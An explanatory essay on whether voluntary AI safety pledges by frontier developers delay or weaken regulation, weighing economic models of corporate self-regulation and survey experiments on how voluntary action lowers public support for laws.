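# Do voluntary AI safety pledges crowd out regulation?

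## What the pledges are and what it means for them to crowd out regulation

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of safety promises to governments. A *voluntary pledge* is a public promise by a company about its own conduct, and its text sets no legal penalty for breaking it. *Regulation* means duties that a law or a public authority imposes, with penalties for breach. Critics of the pledges think they make regulation less likely, while defenders think they help prepare for it.

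Pledges and regulation can overlap, because existing law may apply when a company breaks a voluntary pledge. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the announcement of the first pledge had no enforcement terms. But a company that broke its public commitment could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive practices.

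### The pledges in date order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. These include red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), marking AI-generated images and sound, and publicly reporting what new models can and cannot do (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

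Sixteen companies, including firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, 2024, AGORA's copy). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

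A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its *frontier safety framework* is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common elements*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still found only three frameworks that matched the Seoul terms, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Wildeford's report from the summit, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. By the end of that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had assessed twelve.

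On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It creates no legal requirement and puts no agency in charge, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. The month before, AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary scheme under which the government may examine new models for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the scheme. It therefore fits the definition of a pledge less well, because outsiders can hardly hold anyone to unpublished terms.

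### The interim clause of 2023

On its face, the 2023 pledge was an interim step towards regulation. The companies "intend" their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House introduced the list as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and added that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. When the next eight companies joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described an administration that "moves urgently on regulatory action".

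The clause sets no date, though, and no company promises to support a bill. If the regulations never arrive, the pledge simply continues. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says in Sanger (2026), *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that he and his colleagues knew in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough, and that Biden followed up with an executive order for that reason. The order did not survive the change of president, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments.

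Later pledges are even less specific about what will follow them. The Seoul commitments have no interim clause. In the passage of the 2026 accord that appears in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Codification* means writing the content of a pledge into law.

### A claim about a world without the pledge

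*Crowding out* occurs when a pledge makes regulation later, weaker or less likely than it would have been without the pledge. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge. A law that passes two years after a pledge is signed might otherwise have passed in one, and a legislature that passes nothing might have passed nothing anyway.

A pledge can only crowd out a law that had some chance of passing. If Congress had a one in ten chance of passing an AI safety law in a given year, no pledge could lower that chance by more than ten percentage points. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, published in 2023 by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, described American legislators as still gathering information and "not close to enacting a national AI law". If that was right, there was little federal legislation for the first pledge to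 displace in its first months. Any larger effect would have to show up later, in the timing or content of bills.

Voluntary pledges can crowd out regulation without anyone intending it. When a company restrains itself to prevent a stricter law, this is called *forestalling*. Malhotra (2019), of Stanford's business school, gives the example of JUUL, a maker of vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours. Malhotra says JUUL did this to avoid a ban on all flavoured products or on all sales in shops.

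A broken pledge is easy to mistake for crowding out. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That is a good reason to distrust the pledge, but it isn't evidence that the pledge held back a law. Broken pledges may even lead to regulation, since backsliding can bring public outrage and government action, as Wildeford points out. A pledge that companies keep might therefore crowd out more law than one they break.

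Legislatures also fail to regulate for reasons unrelated to pledges. Party-line disputes, uninterested leaders and intense lobbying helped kill social media bills in the years before 2023, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023). MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that partisan divides also stopped a federal privacy law, and that California and 19 other states passed their own laws instead. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives were asking for rules two weeks before the 2026 accord and still not getting them. A company risks little by asking for regulation in general, so the episode does not clear the industry of blame, but it does show that much inaction can have other causes.

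*Federal preemption* is the legal rule by which US federal law overrides state law, which a pledge cannot do. It gets confused with crowding out partly because political scientists also use "preempt" to mean "forestall". *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019), for example, is about firms that restrain themselves to head off stricter rules.

### The ossification argument

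The critics' full case takes in more than crowding out. *Ossification* is what happens when a standard meant to be provisional hardens, and nobody raises or replaces it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Pledges reduce the demand for law, or the will of lawmakers to pass it.
2. The standard that pledges set is low, and it stays low.
3. Pledges make companies look safer than they are.
4. So the public ends up less protected than it would have been without the pledges.

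Support for premise 1 comes mostly from memories of earlier fights over technology. According to Axios, members of both parties had learned from political advertising, online privacy and content moderation that promises of self-regulation "lead to bills dying", because companies answer lawmakers' proposals with new promises. Some supporters of the pledges expect the same effect and welcome it. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a sympathetic commentary on the 2023 commitments, expresses the hope that such guidelines "could ease the pressure" for top-down control. Neither source measures the effect, but it is telling that both people who worry about it and people who welcome it expect the pressure to fall.

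Premise 2 rests on how companies agree on a shared text. The *lowest common denominator* is the level of duty that the least willing signatory will accept. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien found two gaps in the 2023 text. It has no rule on when a company may release its model weights for anyone to download, which Meta and most of the other companies disagreed about, and it doesn't specify what effect bad red-teaming results should have on a decision to release. A pledge's *breadth* is the share of an industry that joins it, and its *depth* is how far it goes beyond what the law requires or the company already does. In an example from Malhotra, a pledge by half the makers of plastic packaging to use 70% recycled content is deep and narrow, while a pledge by all of them to use 30% is broad and shallow. Critics suspect that AI pledges are broad and shallow.

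The model-specific pledges of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without having to follow them. Leading companies were also already doing part of what the pledges called for, such as hiring outsiders to test their models for safety.

The claim "stays low" is harder to defend from the texts alone. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope of its pledges to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies behind the frontier. The Seoul text repeats the eight items of 2023 nearly word for word, but it adds the thresholds and the promise to hold back a model that crosses them. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition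 and then interpret the results. It also acknowledges that they have invested more in safety than any law required.

Premise 3 alleges *safety-washing*, which means presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct warrants. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), then head of public policy at Mozilla, wrote that a promise without penalties or a watchdog is a mere handshake. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns of "symbolic compliance", which signals safety but gives governments little real control. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory had promised in 2023. They warn that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing.

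Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion depends on sizes. Take some invented figures. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing without a pledge and a 20% chance with one. Call the protection from the law L, and call V whatever the pledge adds to what companies would have done anyway. Suppose also that the law, once passed, replaces the pledge. Then:

- without the pledge, the public can expect 0.3L;
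- with the pledge, it can expect 0.2L + 0.8V.

The pledge leaves people worse off only if 0.1L is greater than 0.8V, so the law would have to protect them more than eight times as well as the pledge does. This condition is hard to meet if the pledge gives people substantial protection. If V is zero, any crowding out is a loss, and V could be negative if false reassurance makes people careless. The calculation leaves out laws that arrive late or weakened, which would make the condition easier to meet. The critics therefore need both premise 1 and a low V, because a weak pledge that displaces no law and reassures nobody is useless but not harmful.

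A strong pledge that displaces a clumsy law might leave society better off. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, crowding out can sometimes raise welfare because self-regulation saves transaction costs, though the gain may be smaller than under government regulation and depends on firms making a genuine effort.

### The baseline effect

Defenders claim that pledges have the opposite effect, called the *baseline effect*. It occurs when a pledge makes regulation come sooner, or makes it stronger or easier to write, than it would have been without the pledge.

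Wildeford argues that rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance because lawmakers do not yet know which duties will work and which will backfire. He cites US environmental review as a warning, since a full assessment can take more than four years and hold up clean energy projects. A pledge lets companies try a practice before anyone makes it compulsory. In his account, a single firm first writes its own policy, as Anthropic did. Governments then bring several firms together behind a common goal, and the practices that prove workable become industry custom. If too few firms follow the custom, or if it is not good enough, lawmakers write it into law and can add duties that no company volunteered. He argues that this happened in aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations and those standards later became a foundation for federal rules.

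Pledges can also affect court decisions without a new statute. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what comparable companies do, so skipping a practice that has spread through a pledge can count against a firm.

Supporters of the 2023 pledge described it as a step toward regulation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, 2023). This has partly happened, since legislation now draws on the companies' frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

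The last step, the decision to codify, is the weakest because nothing in a pledge requires it. Wildeford himself doubts there is time for the slow route with AI, since aviation had decades to work out its standards and could learn from accidents that were terrible but local.

Crowding out and the baseline effect can also occur together. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A law that came later but was easier to write would be evidence of both effects, which is a reason to look at a law's timing, strength and drafting separately.

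### What would tell the two apart

The most direct evidence of crowding out would be a lawmaker citing a pledge as the reason not to act. In July 2023, Axios instead quoted US Senator Richard Blumenthal calling the commitments "insufficient without new laws", and reported that Senators Ed Markey, Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner also said Congress had to legislate. Such statements mean little if no bill follows. Officials who do rely on a pledge tend to be less explicit. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", which comes close to using a pledge as a reason to wait. On the day of the 2026 accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted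 at White House* (2026). Unless he linked the lack of legislation to the accord, the timing is only a coincidence.

Bills that lose support after companies sign a pledge would be stronger evidence than statements, because votes and co-sponsors are harder to fake. Klobuchar's Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising, is the kind of case to look for, because she was fighting for it before social media platforms introduced their own transparency measures. A drop in support proves little unless it is larger than the drop for similar bills on subjects where companies promised nothing.

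Statutes that adopt the content of a pledge are evidence for the baseline effect, especially when they exceed the pledge or bind companies that never signed it. A statute that copies a pledge without going further is ambiguous evidence. The law may have been possible only because the practice already existed, or the pledge may have set a ceiling and replaced an earlier, stricter draft. The drafting history can sometimes show which happened.

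The remaining option is to compare places that had a pledge first with places that had no pledge, or had law first. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, drawing on the European Commission's explanation, notes that companies in the European Union may choose whether to follow the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, but the underlying transparency duties are law. Such a code can hardly prevent the law it rests on, although it might still lead companies to carry out their duties less strictly. Places with no pledge are harder to find. The Seoul signatories came from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the laboratories apply their safety policies identically across jurisdictions. A legislator anywhere can therefore point to those policies. Most of the usable variation is in whether law, or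 a credible threat of it, came before the pledge, and countries that differ in this also differ in their party systems, courts and number of domestic frontier developers.

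## Why a company might restrain itself to avoid a law

A company that restrains itself to avoid a law accepts a cost now to avoid a larger one that might never have come. Economists have modelled this choice mostly for polluters. In their models, companies have a reason to make pledges and the public has a reason to stop asking for a law. The critics' first premise depends on both.

### The cost of campaigning

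*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, starts from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. People have to find out how pollution affects them, work out which remedies would help, agree on a strategy and then lobby. Organising is easier for firms because there are fewer of them and they know their own costs, so the model sets their cost of organising at zero.

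The model has three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be nothing.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the firms have to cut.
3. The firms produce and sell their goods at the costs that result.

The firms can predict how the public will react, so they choose their voluntary cut with the second stage in mind. Call that cut V. A campaign would add a compulsory cut M, at a cost to each person of m for lobbying and f for organising. If U is what a given amount of pollution control is worth to a person, after allowing for higher prices, people stay out of politics when

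U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f.

The firms look for the smallest V that satisfies this condition. They offer it only if it leaves them with more profit than they would make by doing nothing at first, then fighting the campaign and obeying the resulting law. The offer can work because people have to campaign to get protection through a law, so they will accept less protection if it is voluntary. The firms keep the public out of politics by making inaction more attractive. This differs from the usual way a business keeps a competitor out of its market, which is to make entry less attractive.

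How much firms offer depends on how hard it is to organise a campaign for a law. If it is very hard, no campaign is coming and firms offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. If it is very easy, an offer big enough to prevent a campaign may cost them more than the law would, so they again offer nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell from a missing pledge alone whether a company faces no threat of a law or is sure that one is coming.

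When there are several firms, each would rather let the others restrain themselves. They can still prevent a campaign without an agreement if the necessary cut is small, because each firm will do its share if it knows the effort would fail without it. Larger cuts require coordination, so Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition authorities should let companies agree on voluntary limits. The AI pledges are joint promises of roughly this kind, hosted by a government.

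### An illustrative example

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and cost the industry 8. Campaigning for it would cost the public 6, so a successful campaign would leave the public 4 better off. A pledge worth 4 would leave the public just as well off without a campaign. If that pledge cost the industry 2, the industry would offer it to avoid the law, and the public would gain nothing by refusing.

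| | Gross protection | Cost of organising | Public's net gain | Cost to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law after a campaign | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Pledge that companies keep | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pledge that only looks worth 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 or less |
| Strict law after an accident | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Pledge big enough after an accident | 8 | 0 | 8 | must be below 8 |

The pledge costs the industry 6 less than the law would, and the public saves the same amount by not having to organise. Apart from the cost of organising, the law and the pledge have the same net benefit, since each provides 2 more in protection than it costs the industry. The whole saving from avoiding a political fight therefore goes to the industry. Gross protection falls from 10 to 4. This matters most to people whom the law would have protected without any effort on their part, such as people in other countries,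 because they lose 6 in protection and have no organising costs to save.

Now suppose that the pledge is really worth 1 but the public believes it is worth 4. People still don't campaign, and they end up with 1 instead of the 4 that a campaign would have brought them. Maxwell and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the public sees what firms have done. That assumption is optimistic for AI, because outsiders can observe little of what happens inside a frontier developer. The public's mistake also gives the industry a reason to offer a hollow pledge, which usually costs less than a real one that looks just as good.

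Companies might also make a pledge worth 4 while it lasts, then withdraw it once the political moment has passed. If organising still costs 6, people can campaign then for the law worth 10 and come out 4 ahead. The withdrawal does lasting damage only if campaigning has become harder in the meantime, perhaps because a sympathetic majority has lost an election or newspapers have stopped covering the issue. If organising now costs 12, a law worth 10 no longer justifies a campaign, and the public ends up with nothing. People who foresaw this would have campaigned at the start, so the tactic works only on those who trust the pledge to last.

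An accident, by contrast, puts the subject on the front pages and angers people who had never thought about it, which might cut the cost of organising from 6 to 2. A campaign would then leave the public 8 better off, so a pledge would have to be worth at least 8 to stop it. The industry will offer that much only if doing so costs it less than the law would. The old pledge worth 4 is too small in either case, so a pledge that prevents a law in quiet years may fail to do so after an accident.

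### When everyone gains

In the example, the public is exactly as well off under the kept pledge as it would be under the law. Maxwell and colleagues, however, find that under one main condition, voluntary restraint that prevents a campaign leaves both the firms and the public better off than a law without restraint would.

The reason is that in the model the voluntary cuts stay in place even if people campaign. In the example, suppose a campaign on top of the pledge would bring total protection to 11 instead of 10. Campaigning would then leave the public 5 better off, so the firms have to offer 5 to prevent it, and the public gains 1 compared with the original law.

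Voluntary cuts give people less to campaign for, so they lobby less. The cuts also make further cuts more expensive for firms, so the firms lobby harder. Any later law therefore requires less of the firms. If lobbying by one side does not greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works, the law's requirements shrink by less than the voluntary cut, and total protection rises. Otherwise, total protection might not rise, and people who accept the restraint could end up worse off than if they had campaigned against firms that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues offer no evidence on how often real legislatures meet this condition.

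Even when everyone gains, the public may be poorly protected. Large groups have more trouble than small ones getting their members to contribute, so in this model lobbying produces a weaker law than would be best for society, and voluntary restraint can be weaker still.

Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, later made the optimistic case in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). He thinks the public is "unlikely to be harmed", because campaigners keep the money and effort they would have spent and can use them if the industry does too little. This is a fair answer if people can tell that the industry has done too little, and if a later campaign takes no more money and effort than one now would have. But people can't tell this when a pledge is hollow, and a campaign can take more money and effort by the time a company withdraws its pledge.

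His example of forestalling is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry created after the gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The industry's trade association required every member to commit to it. One of its main aims was to avoid what the industry saw as excessive government intervention, and Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called it "the industry's franchise to operate". According to Maxwell and colleagues, who cite a 1990 article by Jayne Barnard, Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Statements like these are better evidence of motive than any model, but they don't show whether a law would otherwise have passed.

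### The test on toxic chemicals

If the model is right, firms should restrain themselves more when a law looks more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. They describe the chemicals as unregulated, yet total releases fell by 40% over the period. A federal law had begun to require factories to report what they released, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. That made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting.

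To measure the threat of a law, the researchers counted members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents of each state. Members care about pollution, and a group that already exists doesn't have to pay to get started. The researchers compared membership with toxic releases relative to the value of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Since pollution might itself affect who joins or where environmentalists live, they first predicted membership from factors such as education and the Republican vote share, then used the prediction in place of the actual number.

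States with more predicted members had lower releases. Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average, and the average state had 2.2 members per thousand. The effect is modest but not trivial. Dirtier states also caught up with cleaner ones, except for Montana. Maxwell and colleagues suspect that organising remained too expensive there, and they point to a copper company's long domination of the state. This is a guess, since Montana could differ from other states for many reasons.

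A weakness of the statistical method is that education and party allegiance can affect pollution without any threat of a law, for example through the kinds of factories a state attracts. Predicted membership then picks up those influences too. Firms also faced pressures other than the fear of a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite James Hamilton's finding that companies in the new register lost stock value on the day the figures came out, and Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's finding that those with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their peers. Investors may have been pricing in future regulation, but they may equally have worried about lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

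More importantly for the critics of AI pledges, the test doesn't examine whether any state gave up a law because firms had restrained themselves. It only links a greater threat of law to more restraint, and crowding out depends on both steps.

### When the government does the asking

In the model, firms move first and the government only responds to lobbying, but the White House invited AI companies to make their 2023 pledges. Lyon argues that American governments tend to launch such voluntary programmes when resistance has made a law impossible, whereas industries restrain themselves when they face a strong threat of one.

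His case is climate policy under President Clinton. Early in 1993 the administration floated several taxes on energy, but opposition was fierce, and by June the administration had decided to abandon the effort. Later that year it presented a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. On this account, the voluntary programmes did not crowd out the tax, because they came after it had failed.

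But Lyon sees a harm that arises before anyone signs a pledge. If an industry expects the government to offer a voluntary programme whenever a bill fails, it has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill, so the prospect of a pledge can make a law less likely. That prospect also gives companies a reason to hold back on restraining themselves, since the government may later reward them for that restraint. This kind of crowding out would be very hard to detect in AI policy, because the pledge would look like a substitute for a law that would have failed anyway.

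The economists have not been entirely consistent about what such programmes indicate. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to cut the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of other chemicals in the register fell by 22%. In the 1998 paper, Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have worked as a warning of federal regulation to come. Five years later Lyon, one of those colleagues, described government programmes in general as a sign that no such threat exists. Both can be true in different cases, so researchers need to check in each case whether the government was threatening a law when it asked for a pledge.

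### A company and a regulator waiting for each other

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* replaces the legislature with a regulator who can act at any time. Their model is dynamic, so it can explain when companies restrain themselves as well as how much. They use "private politics" to mean self-regulation by companies together with pressure from activists, such as boycotts.

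A company facing a regulator would like to carry on as before, but it would rather restrain itself than have rules imposed on it. The regulator wants the company to change, and would rather it did so voluntarily, because writing and administering rules is expensive. So each has a reason to wait for the other to give in, a situation game theorists call a *war of attrition*.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the waiting works. Each month without restraint does harm worth 1, and introducing a rule costs the regulator 10. Waiting another month is worthwhile for the regulator only if there is at least a 10% chance that the company will restrain itself in that month and make the rule unnecessary. The company saves 2 for each month it holds out, but a rule would cost it 20 more than restraining itself. It therefore holds out only if the chance of a rule that month is no more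 than 10%. When both chances are exactly 10%, neither side would gain by changing course, and one of them acts after about five months on average. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would act at once, as long as the harm would otherwise last more than ten months.

In this version the regulator gains nothing from waiting, because the harm in the meantime offsets its expected savings. The company ends up 20 better off than under an immediate rule, the same as if it had restrained itself immediately. Activists lose, because they care about the harm and don't share in the regulator's savings. This matches Egorov and Harstad's finding that, with an active regulator, private politics helps firms and hurts activists.

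A regulator waits longer when a rule is more expensive to administer. If the rule costs the regulator 20 instead of 10, a 5% monthly chance of voluntary restraint is enough to keep it waiting. AI rules that need expert staff and access to unreleased models are expensive to administer, so the argument is somewhat persuasive for them.

Without a regulator, the results reverse. Activists can then win something only by pressing the company directly, and a company that can restrain itself becomes worth boycotting. The option to self-regulate therefore helps the activists and hurts the company. This means voluntary restraint is most useful to a company when a regulator is ready to act, which fits the critics' suspicion better than the idea that pledges merely fill a gap.

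Egorov and Harstad call activism a *strategic substitute* for public regulation, which means that more of one makes the other less worthwhile. If a regulator is likely to act anyway, activists have less to gain from a boycott. If private pressure has already changed a company's behaviour, the regulator has less reason to impose a rule. Egorov and Harstad see this pattern when they compare the United States, which has more self-regulation and activism, with Europe, which has more public regulation. The comparison is consistent with their model, but the two places also differ in their courts, parties and traditions of government, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

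### Pledges that companies can take back

Egorov and Harstad assume that a company cannot undo its self-regulation. Maxwell and colleagues make a similar assumption, writing that restraint that isn't binding has "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". They have in mind binding measures such as building cleaner equipment into a factory, or a logging company selling an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees.

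Most of an AI pledge is easy to reverse. A company can stop testing its models or change its thresholds by issuing a new version of a document, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Some of what companies do under a pledge is harder to undo. They can't recover money spent on protecting model weights, and a published test result stays public. But companies remain free to break the promises that would matter most in a crisis, such as not releasing a dangerous model, because those promises concern future decisions.

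If lawmakers and the public fully understand that a company can revoke its pledge, they will give it little weight, and it shouldn't hold back a law. In that case, the models support the critics less than they first appear to. But if people treat the pledge as permanent, it can stop a campaign for a law as effectively as new equipment would, and the company can still revoke it afterwards. That outcome is worse for the public than any in either model.

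A company may also keep a revocable pledge because it expects regulators to respond to any backsliding. The regulator then has to keep watching, which uses up part of the administrative saving that made self-regulation attractive. The pledge also lasts only as long as the threat of regulation, which leads to a prediction that neither model makes: companies that signed to avoid a law can be expected to weaken their pledges when a law becomes less likely, and not only when the technology changes.

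Maxwell and colleagues mention that a company can also make its restraint binding by using advertising to tie its public image irrevocably to that restraint. An AI company that sells itself as the safe choice has done something like this. Its reputation may hold it to a pledge more firmly than the pledge's text does, but customers would have to notice a change and care about it.

### Restraint that invites a law

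Unlike the companies in the models so far, the one in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) restrains itself because it wants a law. It can use a cleaner technology more cheaply than its competitor can. The government would require the technology if it were cheap, but it doesn't know the cost and expects it to be too high. The efficient firm adopts the technology voluntarily, which shows that compliance is affordable, and the government then requires it of both firms. The efficient firm gains because its competitor's costs rise by more than its own.

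In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, each firm earns 0.111, in arbitrary units, and sells at a price of 0.333 when there is no rule. The cleaner technology adds 0.125 to the efficient firm's cost per unit and 0.375 to the competitor's. A rule requiring both firms to use it raises the efficient firm's profit to 0.141 and cuts the competitor's to 0.016.

If the efficient firm adopts the technology early, it alone bears the extra cost at first, and it earns only 0.063 in that period. It gives up about 0.049 to gain about 0.030 later. Adopting early can therefore be profitable only if the later period counts for at least 1.65 times as much, for example because it lasts longer. These figures are for the case in Denicolò's example where the technology is too expensive for a rule to be worth having. A firm that cares enough about the future may adopt the technology anyway, as a bluff, and the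 government will sometimes respond with a rule that does more harm than good. If the technology costs the efficient firm nothing extra, it always adopts early.

In a second version, the competitor hasn't yet entered the market and a rule would keep it out. The incumbent earns 0.141 if the rule raises its costs by 0.25 per unit but leaves it alone in the market, and 0.111 if it shares an unregulated market. A leading AI company could have the same reason to welcome duties that start-ups can't afford. In this case a pledge would lead to more regulation, though not necessarily regulation that benefits the public.

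Denicolò admits that the conditions are restrictive. The efficient firm must profit from the rule even though its own costs rise. The rule must benefit society if compliance is cheap but not otherwise, and the government must be unwilling to act until it learns more.

Two cases suggest that a company's voluntary action can encourage stricter regulation. When California tightened its petrol standards in the early 1990s, the industry's association fought the new rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had already developed a cleaner petrol and asked the state to base the standard on that fuel. DuPont, the world's leading producer of the chemicals known as CFCs, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them after new evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out completely. According to Lyon in *Regulation*, many people credited DuPont's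 move with bringing about the tighter standard, and DuPont gained most from it because it was ahead in developing substitutes.

Restraint has to last if it is to forestall a law, but it can work as a signal even if it is temporary. In Denicolò's model, the efficient firm can go back to the old technology if no rule follows, and its restraint is still informative because it has already given up some profit. If the switch had to be permanent, signalling would be more expensive and less common. It therefore matters less for signalling than for forestalling that companies can revoke their AI pledges. But the firm has to act. An announcement alone would not be credible, because the firm wants the rule whatever its compliance costs and would claim that compliance was affordable in any case. Lawmakers learn little about costs from a signature on an AI pledge, and much more from a company's paying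 for outside tests for a year.

A regulator can also learn from restraint that nobody intended as a signal. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, study firms that face both a pollution standard and an emissions tax. Such a firm may cut emissions more than the standard requires to save tax, which reveals its costs. The regulator can start with a relaxed standard, watch what firms do and then set a better one. This resembles the defenders' view of pledges as a trial run for law. However, firms in this model reveal their costs because of the tax, and an AI pledge has nothing comparable. Companies decide for themselves how far to go and how much to disclose.

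In a 2016 book chapter, Lyon and Maxwell add a danger for companies that try to forestall a law. If the attempt fails, their restraint can lead to stricter treatment, since they have shown that they can afford it. A company that expects this may do less voluntarily. It may also keep quiet about how cheap its safety measures are, which would deprive lawmakers of the information that defenders hope pledges will provide.

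### Telling the motives apart

The two kinds of model predict different behaviour after a company signs a pledge. A company that signs to forestall a law does best if none ever passes, so it should oppose bills that go beyond its pledge. A signalling company may lobby for a bill, particularly one that requires what it already does and its competitors don't. Forestalling also works best when an industry acts together, while signalling depends on companies in the industry having conflicting interests.

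By this test, the joint AI pledges look more like forestalling, while Anthropic's decision to write a safety framework before other companies looks more like signalling. But companies also sign joint pledges to please an administration, and a company might write a framework because it fears accidents. Lobbying on a particular bill is better evidence than a pledge or a framework, provided that the bill would burden the company.

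The models show that a company that cares only about profit can have good reason to restrain itself to avoid a law, and that the public can have good reason to let it. They don't show that any AI company did so. That would require a real prospect of a law, a company that restrained itself because of that prospect, and a public or its representatives who wanted less law once they saw the restraint. The economists assume the last condition, and Malhotra and colleagues tested it with survey experiments on voters, activists and officials.

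## Experiments on whether voluntary action lowers support for regulation

In the economists' models, the public loses interest in a law once companies have restrained themselves. Researchers have tested this by telling a randomly chosen group of participants about voluntary action, telling the rest nothing, and then asking everyone how much they support a law. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in support between them is almost certainly due to the information about voluntary action.

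### Getting the whole industry to join

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, who can all push for a law. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including plastic food packaging and neonicotinoids, which are insecticides that harm bees. Participants rated their support for strict regulation, such as a complete ban, from 0 to 100. In some versions, they first read that companies were already acting on the problem. These versions differed in whether all the companies in the industry or only half had joined, and in whether they had promised a lot or a little.

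The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation society, and 1,722 petition signers. Another 1,708 participants came from the general public, and two further samples consisted of 923 and 608 officials. Audubon's affiliates were firm supporters of regulation, with an average rating of 69 if they read nothing about voluntary action. Those who did read about it gave lower ratings:

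| | Companies promise a little | Companies promise a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Half the companies join | 67 (2 lower) | 66 (3 lower) |
| All the companies join | 55 (14 lower) | 49 (20 lower) |

Support for the law depended much more on how many companies joined the pledge than on how ambitious it was. Extending a modest pledge from half the industry to all of it lowered support by another 12 points, while making an industry-wide pledge more ambitious lowered it by only another 6. When only half the companies joined, the pledge's ambition made almost no difference.

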